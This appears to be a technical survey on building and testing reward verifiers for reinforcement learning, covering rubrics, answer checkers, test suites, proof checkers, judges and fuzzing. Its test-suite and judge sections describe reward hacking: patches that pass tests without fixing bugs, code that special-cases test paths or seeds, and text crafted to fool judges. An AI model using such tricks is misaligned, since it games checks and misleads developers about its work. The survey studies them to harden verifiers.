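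Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, build one list of errors for a whole field instead of a rubric for each problem. A language model first shortens each failed solution to the steps that affected its answer, so that the list won't include errors from ideas the solver abandoned. It then compares those steps with the correct solution, if there is one, and records the error, a keyword for finding it, and details that help a judge recognise it. The lists for software, mathematics and chemical engineering each have about 250 errors. To grade a new solution, the judge picks the relevant keywords, checks for the errors filed under them, and rejects the solution if it finds any.

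With these lists, judges classified solutions up to 11.6% more accurately. Sanders and colleagues also report that training a model with rewards from these judges could raise its accuracy by 45% compared with using an ordinary judge. The model's accuracy came close to that of training on verified answers, while using as few as a fifth as many of them.

If any one error is enough to reject a solution, a longer list of errors makes the judge more likely to reject correct solutions. Suppose the judge checks a correct solution for 20 possible errors and wrongly reports each one 1% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the judge will reject about 18% of correct solutions. A team should therefore also test the list on known correct solutions and remove the entries that cause the most false alarms.

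### Criteria learned from expert writing

Sometimes a team has plenty of good expert work but no explanation of what makes it good. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta used such work to expose a fault in standard rubrics. They removed one section from a high-quality research paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges scored both versions with rubrics generated for that section, the replacement won every time. *on slop 1* reports a smaller comparison of human paragraphs and model rewrites. Its author, ranking them blind, preferred the human text 90% of the time, while an AI judge preferred it 5% of the time.

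The Meta team's first rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could earn these points by summarizing the whole paper in one section, while the human author lost points for leaving out what the section didn't need. The extra criteria made a good answer fail, whereas in the phenytoin case the dangerous answer passed because the rubric lacked criteria.

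The team then had a language model revise the instructions for generating rubrics. In each round, the model received the average difference between the human and AI scores and the cases where the rubric had failed. It had to raise the human scores relative to the AI scores by rewarding real quality, not superficial signs of human authorship. The team used 8 papers for revision and 5 for validation. On the validation papers, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the AI's favour to 2.76 in the human's. The new criteria rewarded sections that kept to their purpose and used carefully chosen details.

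Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the learned rubrics. In blind comparisons, they preferred its writing to the untrained version's by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. On Wikipedia articles, its rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge they used in training was too weak for that task.

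The evidence doesn't support Meta researcher Jason Weston's claim, made when he announced the work in September, that "we've solved the AI slop problem" (reported in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). The researchers themselves made the 38 human judgements, which compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with expert writing. The learned rubrics also didn't always favour the experts. On the second of the three paper-writing rubrics, with GPT-5.6 as the judge, eight of the ten models outscored the human authors.

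The method also assumes that the human version is better, so a learned criterion may pick out human habits unrelated to quality. For medicine or finance, a team would do better to pair a correct answer with a plausible one that an expert has confirmed is wrong, and then have the expert review any criteria the model proposes.

### Expert-written and machine-written rubrics

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write. For HealthBench, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. For PRBench, Scale AI had 182 legal and financial professionals write 19,356 criteria, about 18 per task, and had other experts review them. OpenAI also found that HealthBench's AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That test used 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it is weaker evidence of how well the grader applies the thousands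 of criteria that were each written for just one conversation.

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for the most direct comparison of expert and machine rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then scored its answers to 1,000 others against the physicians' criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
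| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The machine-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer. Their 1.1-point lead is too small to mean much, though if anything the test favoured the physicians' rubrics, since physicians had also written the scoring criteria. Without a reference answer, the machine-written rubrics barely improved on an overall score from a judge that had the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues call that improvement significant, but it is only 0.3 points and they give no margin of error.

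Experts therefore seem to contribute mainly by knowing the right answer, which a model can then turn into criteria. Scale AI also employed most of this team and has an interest in showing that expert input matters, though a finding that machines can write the criteria doesn't obviously help it sell expert rubrics. The comparison used a small, older-generation model and measured average quality, so it doesn't show whether machine-written rubrics catch rare, dangerous errors equally well.

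A model that writes a rubric can also copy mistakes from the question. One of the team's sample science prompts asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. The word is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", which a chemist would have corrected before writing the rubric.

In finance, the evidence is less direct. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates rubrics with expert guidance and compares them with rubrics written by experts. It reproduced 80.8% of the experts' criteria, including the expected values, on one benchmark, 60.8% on another and 40.7% on a third. The lowest figure is partly because the experts' rubrics for that benchmark list many facts that the questions don't ask for. Even at 80.8%, about a fifth of the experts' criteria are missing, and the percentage doesn't show whether they concern layout or serious errors.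 *Rubricon* (2026) instead checks whether generated and expert rubrics rank the same responses similarly. This comparison is closer to what matters in training, though two rubrics can agree on most responses and still disagree about the few that would do harm.

In an October 2026 study, Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite general-knowledge questions so that a search system would find the answer. Adding a rubric based on about 100 expert judgements to the automatic search score used as a reward raised the share of questions with an answer in the top three results from 71.9% to 74.0%. The headline 6-point improvement is over a model trained on a simple hit-or-miss reward, which did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The study is sometimes relevant to this question because it comes from a financial company, but it tested neither financial questions nor machine-written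 rubrics, so it doesn't show that a model couldn't have written an equally good rubric.

Surge AI uses its own ComplexConstraints benchmark, which has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, to argue for having experts write criteria. The company points out that a program can check a word limit or a ban on commas without understanding the task, and that a model can learn to follow such rules by reflex. The observation is sound, but it supports demanding criteria in general, not only those Surge AI's experts write.

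Many teams will do best by having experts and models write the rubric together. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a financial research benchmark, experts drafted the rubrics, GPT-5.4 made the criteria clearer and more detailed, and at least three other experts reviewed the result. A team with less expert time can let a model write the first draft from a reference answer that an expert has checked. The expert can then focus on the top-scoring wrong answers, the penalties and the final trial, where non-experts would find a model's mistakes hardest to notice.

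## Choosing an automatic checker and knowing how it errs

Many tasks don't need a rubric. If the answer is a number, a program or a formal proof, a team can use a cheaper checker that follows fixed rules to compare the number with a known answer, run the program or verify the proof. These checkers also make errors, but the errors are fairly predictable once a team knows how the checker works.

### Answer checkers

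An answer checker often finds the final answer by looking for the box that the policy was instructed to put it in. It normalises the answer and the reference, for example by removing spaces and putting fractions into a standard form, then tests whether the two are equivalent. It can compare their characters, compare their numerical values within a tolerance, or use algebra software to check whether their difference is zero.

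If the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5, a checker that compares characters will wrongly reject the answer. Comparing numerical values avoids this error, as does using algebra to confirm that 1/2 − 0.5 = 0. But if the policy ends its sentence with a full stop and the checker extracts "0.5.", even an algebraic checker may fail to parse it.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four common checkers on the results. Every rewrite is therefore correct, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to label the answers. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle.

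| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser in the style of *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade of characters, then values, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions and similar forms it couldn't parse |
| Math-Verify, reading typeset mathematics | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

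On rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, the string normaliser rejected 25.4% and the plain version of Math-Verify 19.1%.

These percentages depend heavily on which rewrites Xin chose. About half of the rewrites given to the typeset version of Math-Verify changed only whitespace or punctuation, and these caused 93.0% of its rejections. It accepted about 97% of the others. Excluding 2,000 synthetic reference answers also narrows the range across the four checkers to 57.5–88.3%. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how many correct responses a training run would lose. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, which shows that the configuration matters a great deal. The audit also shows that stripping stray punctuation before the comparison would prevent many of the errors.

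The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. Training code that turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0 will still penalize those correct answers. A team should count missing verdicts separately, because fixing them requires a better parser rather than a more lenient comparison.

The best evidence on real responses comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They ran three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, after confirming that these closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers on average, and one accepted just 78% on the hardest dataset. On general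 science questions, the three checkers accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers.

The checkers rejected correct answers such as 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. They also rejected correct answers more often when these came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only stronger models solve, because the answers to those problems tend to be harder to compare. A checker that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

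*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The team had generated about a million responses, so the checker probably rejected somewhat more than one in ten of the correct ones, roughly in line with the mathematics results above.

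Answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but a loose tolerance can cause them to. Xin's cascade treated two numbers as equal if they differed by at most one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. A team that tested it only on small numbers would have missed this. A checker should require an exact match for counts and allow a tolerance only for measured quantities.

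Checkers can accept wrong scientific outputs and reject correct ones. In an audit of 1,200 cases, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found that a checker had accepted two wrong circuit outputs because they fell within its tolerance. All six of the checker's false rejections involved a correct surface that the response had divided into a different mesh.

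An answer checker suits short answers with one accepted form. To choose one, the developers of the reasoning model Skywork-OR1 read sample solutions by hand, then ran the remaining candidate checkers on the same responses. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can also alter the reference answer, so the error may not be in the response.

### Test suites

A program usually earns the reward only if it passes every test, but a wrong program can do that too. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the tests use the pairs (2, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 9), a program that always returns the second number passes.

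The same thing happens with much larger programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported issues in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches and compared how the passing ones and the reference patch behaved. On 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

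Gupta and Joshi give the figure as 28.5%, which comes from the first version of Rajan's paper. That version counted three tasks where the only patches that passed the tests were the correct fix. An auditor therefore has to confirm that a patch is wrong as well as that it passes the tests.

The rate depends on both the tests and the model attacking them. Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, broke far more of them. Some patches that differ from the reference may be valid alternatives, so the last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

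| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A policy in training doesn't have access to the reference patch, so the bottom row is closest to training conditions. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve software projects.

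A policy that is trying to solve the task will write fewer such patches than an attacker. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on how the verdicts of two reviewers are combined. One patch special-cased the exact path that the test checked. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned prepared answers from a table. In a newer dataset from NVIDIA, the rate was 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases, and the probes could have missed some errors.

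When a model writes extra tests to repair a test suite, those tests need checking too. Of 105 model-written repair tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch, so adding them to the suite would have replaced false positives with false negatives. An AI judge didn't solve the problem. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it ruled that a test would block a wrong patch and running the code could check that ruling.

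The survey also repeats the claim from the paper's first version that a repair loop fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. Three of the 11 turned out not to be faulty, and running the tests confirmed repairs on only 2 of the other 8, partly because a bug made the new tests target the wrong patches. Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test passes on the reference patch and fails on the incorrect one. Under that rule, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 incorrect fixes in the older training data.

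Automatic checkers can still accept wrong solutions after extensive repairs. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 then found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks without solving them.

Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen, for example, when a test requires a function name that the issue never mentions. A team should therefore run any test suite on several different correct programs as well as the reference solution.

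Test suites are still the best choice for most programs, because running the code gives better evidence than any judge can. For outputs such as tables or fitted parameters, a team can deliberately damage the reference output and check whether the suite rejects it. Rajan did this on 40 scientific tasks and found 5 loose graders, one of which checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. An AI agent that spent up to an hour per task trying to cheat had not succeeded on any of the four tasks it had finished.

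### Formal proof checkers

Before a policy can write a formal proof, somebody has to translate the problem into a language such as Lean. A small core program called the kernel then checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement is true, so the main remaining risk is a mistranslated problem.

Translation errors can be hard to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b" looks obviously true, but with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2, so the policy can never prove it. If a translation includes assumptions that contradict each other, the policy can prove any conclusion from them.

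Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in all. For 398 of the warnings, a machine could prove that something was wrong. These counts aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and half of the 398 come from a single benchmark. That benchmark declared facts as axioms, which a policy could then cite as proof.

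Someone had to read the translations to find other faults. One translation included an inequality but left out the second half of the problem, which was to say when equality holds. Another stated a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the weaker statement.

Judging whether an omission matters can require some mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise one translation for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, because every subspace has a complement. The translation departs from the textbook, but the theorem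 is still true.

Mistranslations can make a policy look either worse or better than it is. Two AI provers scored zero on 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 of them and the other solved 2. In training, an impossible statement wastes computation, since no response can earn a reward. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because it rewards the policy for solving an easier problem.

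The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof appear to succeed without going through the kernel's usual check. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Teams should use a patched version, list the axioms behind each proof, and run a strict checker such as comparator, which the Lean community built for this purpose.

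Automatic checks for subtraction, division by zero and contradictory assumptions take little effort to run and catch some bad statements. Language models can look for differences in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A mathematician still has to read each statement, although this usually takes much less time than refereeing a proof. A proof checker is a good choice when the task is already formal, or when a team can have a mathematician review the statement of every problem in the training set.

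### Judges

Some answers can be written in too many ways for rules to cover. A judge model with a reference answer can decide whether the two mean the same thing. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues compared Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 on answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. The two disagreed in 168 cases, and human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. This strongly favours a capable judge for answers of this kind, though the comparison doesn't show how often both were wrong.

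On simpler answers, a judge can be much worse than rules. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Most judges in the survey lean towards accepting answers, but some don't. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A team can't infer from the general tendency which way a particular judge errs, so it has to measure the one it plans to use.

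Judges can also approve responses that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of worthless response to 471 problems, some empty of content and others designed to persuade the judge. Every judge that wrote out its reasoning accepted some of them. A small mathematical model had the highest rate, accepting one kind 77.9% of the time. Larger judges usually accepted fewer, though a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted one kind 37.8% of the time.

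Judges trained to give a verdict without first writing any reasoning did much better. The two that Huang and colleagues tested accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of worthless response. One possible reason is that these judges write no reasoning for a misleading response to divert.

The problem hasn't entirely gone away with newer judges. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on made-up cases with a reference answer. The model's only errors were accepting 3 of 60 empty answers. A line of code that rejects empty answers before the judge sees them removes this error, and the study's own software includes this check.

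When there is no reference answer, a judge has to rely on a rubric or its own knowledge. Its errors then vary from one criterion to the next, so a single error rate for the judge is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular criterion.

### Rules first, then a judge

Rules seldom accept a wrong answer, and judges can recognise correct answers in unusual forms. A hybrid checker accepts whatever the rules accept and sends only the rejected responses to a judge.

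The judge has to be stricter than one might expect. Let t and f be the shares of correct and wrong responses that the rules accept. Of the responses the rules reject, let a and b be the shares of correct and wrong ones that the judge accepts. Adding the judge changes J by

(1 − t)·a − (1 − f)·b

Suppose the rules accept 90% of correct responses and no wrong ones, so the change in J is 0.1a − b. A judge that accepts half of the correct answers the rules rejected adds 0.05 to J, but if it also accepts more than 5% of the wrong answers, J falls overall. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers, the same judge could accept up to about 26% of wrong ones before J fell. Hybrids are therefore most useful where the rules reject many correct answers. Even then, J understates the harm from exploitable errors.

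Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a small general-purpose judge as a second check after Math-Verify. The model's average score on mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 using rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the judge to recognise more correct answers. This made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but after about 450 steps the model being trained had learned to get meaningless answers accepted, and its best score was only 55.6. This problem did not appear when they used a judge that gave verdicts directly.

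Xu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, TinyV, trained to spot correct answers that the rules had rejected. It added only 6% overhead to training. Average scores rose by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another, but much of the gain came from the team's own benchmark of hard-to-verify answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Those may be underestimates, because a rule-based checker graded these benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers in unusual forms. The paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, which a team would need to know to use the formula above.

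### A critic that picks one claim to check

A long factual answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking them all takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find the claim most likely to be false, and an outside validator checks only that claim. The critic is rewarded if the claim is false, and the policy, the model that wrote the answer, is rewarded if it is true. The two models train together, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the policy improves.

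Choosing the right claim to check matters more as errors become rarer. The trained policy made about 27 claims per eight-sentence biography, of which 3 were false. Checking one claim at random would find an error only 11% of the time.

The team compared this method with one that checked every claim against Wikipedia:

| Method | Share of claims that were correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
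| No further training | 65.3% | none |
| Check every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's choice | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's method needed less than a fifth as many checks, but a team also has to pay to train and run the critic. The test covered only 50 people's biographies, so the 2.2-point lead is less impressive than the reduction in checks.

The same approach worked for programs, where the critic proposed a test that the program might fail. Training this way on about 2,000 problems gave average scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than training with ordinary tests on 22,000.

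The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic, the share of correct claims was still high, at 82.5%, but this was partly because the policy wrote less, with about 18 correct claims per biography instead of 22. The critic can't detect what a biography leaves out, so a team that cares about completeness has to reward it separately.

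### Matching the checker to the task

The table gives a starting point for each kind of task. Each remedy is the one that takes the least effort to address the usual error, and a team may need more than one.

| Task | Checker | Usual error | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short numerical answer | Answer checker | Rejects correct answers in unusual forms | Strip stray punctuation and compare whole numbers exactly |
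| Matrix, interval or answer in words | Rules, then a judge with a reference answer | The judge accepts wrong or empty answers | Reject empty answers first and use a judge that gives its verdict directly |
| Program | Test suite | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs | Add tests that the reference passes and a known wrong program fails |
| Scientific data or model output | Comparison within a tolerance | Accepts small errors and rejects equivalent forms | Try damaged and reformatted copies of the reference output |
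| Formal proof | Proof checker | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement | Run automatic checks, then have a mathematician read the statement |
| Long factual text | Critic with an outside check | Misses false claims that the critic doesn't pick | Keep training the critic and check a few random claims as well |
| Professional advice | Judge with a rubric | Marks unmet criteria as met | Have an expert write narrow criteria and try them on known wrong answers |

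## Testing a verifier before training

A team that knows the usual error of each kind of checker knows what to look for, but it still has to measure how often its own verifier makes that error. Five tests cover most of what needs checking. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a bug they would have caught wastes experts' time if it is still there during the later tests.

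1. Run the verifier on known correct and known wrong answers.
2. Rewrite correct answers in equivalent forms, and damage them slightly.
3. Generate many cases automatically to look for false positives.
4. Sample the policy's own responses and have experts label them.
5. Compare the verdicts with those of a stronger test suite or a panel of judges.

### Known answers and altered copies

The team can first run the verifier on every reference answer in the training set, which takes minutes. The verifier should accept them all, and a rejection usually means that the parser or the reference is broken. The team can then shuffle the references so that each prompt gets the answer to some other prompt. This produces wrong answers in a realistic format, and the verifier should reject nearly all of them. It should also reject an empty response, a response that stops halfway, and one that only repeats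 the question.

A model used as a judge also needs to be tested on responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" as correct 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Those judges are old, but testing a new one on a few dozen such responses takes almost no effort.

The second test starts from correct answers and alters them. If the reference is y = 2x + 1, then x = (y − 1)/2 describes the same line, and the verifier should accept it. The answer x = y/2 − 1 looks similar but describes a different line, so the verifier should reject it. As in Xin's audit of mathematics checkers and Rajan's test of scientific graders, nobody has to label these cases.

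The same idea works for a judge with a rubric. A team can take an answer that meets every criterion, delete the sentence that meets one of them, and check that the judge's verdict changes on that criterion and on no other. In the phenytoin case, the team would delete only the explanation of the low albumin. If the answer still passes on that criterion, the judge is probably responding to the answer's general quality.

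### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an established way to test software by generating large numbers of awkward inputs to find ones that it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to verifiers. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates responses to them by making particular kinds of change, such as adding a second, contradictory answer. The candidate verifier and a stricter version of it then judge every response, and the program logs each pair of verdicts. The team analyses the logs, starting with the cases that the candidate accepts and the stricter version rejects.

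Ray built deliberately faulty verifiers for simple arithmetic, small programs, and tool calls, in which a model writes a structured request, such as one to schedule an event.

| Task | Faulty rule | Wrong response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number in the response | Mentions the right number, then gives a different final answer |
| Arithmetic | Allows a loose tolerance | Gives a nearby wrong value |
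| Tool call | Checks only that the required fields exist | Fills in the right fields with the wrong values |
| Tool call | Keeps one value when a field appears twice | Gives two conflicting values |
| Program | Runs only the visible tests | Returns stored outputs for those tests |
| Program | Accepts printed text | Prints the expected answer but returns something else |

The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. These figures are weak evidence about verifiers in general, because Ray planted the bugs and chose the changes that would trigger them.

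A team that logs how many wrong responses each repair removes can see which repairs are worth writing first. Of 500 wrong tool calls, the verifier that checked only for required fields accepted 437. Checking the tool's name as well reduced this to 374, checking the values to 187, rejecting extra fields to 124, and rejecting duplicate fields to 62. Requiring the response to contain only the request removed the rest. Of 120 wrong arithmetic answers, the verifier at first accepted 100. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory answers then caught nothing more, and a tighter tolerance removed the remaining 28.

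Ray also ran some of the cases through existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the right value in the text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them was a mistake only if the task required one. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted the 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Its stricter checking rejected no correct answers in these cases, although Ray treats the drop from 50 acceptances to 40 as a drawback of strictness.

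A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them. The result looked like a perfect score because the test included no correct calls, which would have exposed the problem. A team should always report parsing failures separately and include correct answers in every test.

A policy can find a bug in a verifier without access to the verifier's code. Ray drew responses from a fixed pool, looking only at the reward, and found a rewarded wrong answer to an arithmetic task within two tries in 94 of 100 trials and within four tries in all 100. A simple learning rule that made rewarded types of response more frequent ended with an average reward of 0.97, though only 17% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model, so these numbers don't show how fast a real policy would find the same bugs.

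Fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to generate, and it needs a stricter verifier for comparison. A judge often has no stricter version, but a team can search for text that changes its verdict. Gupta and Joshi searched through tokens that a judge is likely to produce. With the tokens they found, false positive rates exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which they treat as an upper bound. When they appended more realistic tokens, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

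### Having experts label the policy's responses

The first three tests use answers that the team made up. The policy's own mistakes may be much harder to catch, especially if the policy is a strong model. In the fourth test, the team therefore samples responses to the training prompts from the policy it is about to train, and experts label them without seeing the verifier's verdicts.

Suppose experts label 400 responses and find 100 correct and 300 wrong.

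| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The verifier accepts 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.8. Of the 120 responses it accepts, 90 (75%) are correct.

The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent responses is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the false positive rate, measured at 10% on 300 responses, this is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. The margin for the share of correct responses accepted is larger, 5.9 points, because it was measured on only 100 cases. Combining the two gives a margin of about 0.07 for J. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many labels.

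The formula assumes that each response is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of several responses to the same prompt. A checker that can't parse one correct answer will probably fail on the next one too. If the errors on n responses have an average correlation of r, those responses carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight responses are worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7. A team that labelled eight responses to each of 50 prompts would have paid for 400 labels and received the equivalent of about 85. Labelling one response to each of 400 prompts costs the same and avoids the problem.

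Most responses that a verifier rejects are plainly wrong, so a team can also learn more about false positives by labelling a larger share of the accepted responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 3,000 of 10,000 sampled responses. The team labels 200 of the accepted responses and finds 50 wrong, then labels 200 of the rejected ones and finds 8 correct. Scaled up to all 10,000, these counts imply that the verifier accepted about 750 wrong responses and rejected about 6,720, a false positive rate of 10%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for 400 responses sampled at random. The team has to scale up the counts before calculating any rates, because accepted responses make up a larger share of the labelled sample than of the policy's output.

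The team should then read the false positives, since J doesn't show which of them the policy could learn to produce. If 12 of the 30 in the first example end with the same kind of confident restatement, the team can add that ending to the 270 wrong responses that the verifier rejected and count how many it now accepts. If many pass, the policy could probably exploit that ending, and the team has to fix the verifier even if its J is high.

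### How often the policy is right

The 75% figure holds only for prompts on which a quarter of the policy's responses are correct. On harder prompts where 5% are correct, 50 of every 1,000 responses are correct and 950 are wrong. The same verifier accepts 45 of the correct responses and 95 of the wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 responses it rewards, or about 32%, are correct. Given the margin of error in the false positive rate, that share could be from about 26% to 42%.

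Even this assumes that the verifier is as accurate on hard prompts as on easy ones. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, a judge without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. If the verifier in the example accepted only 51% of correct responses on the hard prompts, about 21% of the responses it rewarded would be correct. A team should therefore calculate both error rates separately for easy and hard prompts.

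Even if the verifier accepts none of the 300 wrong responses, its false positive rate could still be about 1%. A verifier with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of producing that result, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, about one in six rewarded responses would be wrong on the prompts where 5% of responses are correct. A run of five million responses, half of them wrong, would reward 25,000 wrong ones.

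In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with real questions. They collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had language models attempt them. There were no reference answers, so they built validators from language models. Their main validator had three stages: guessing the question from the answer and comparing the guess with the real question, checking for errors of fact and logic, and judging whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer needed a unanimous vote to pass each stage.

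Answers to 144 of the questions passed. Experts checked 91 of these and accepted 10, or about 11%. A common fault was citing a source that did not exist, which the validator had not detected.

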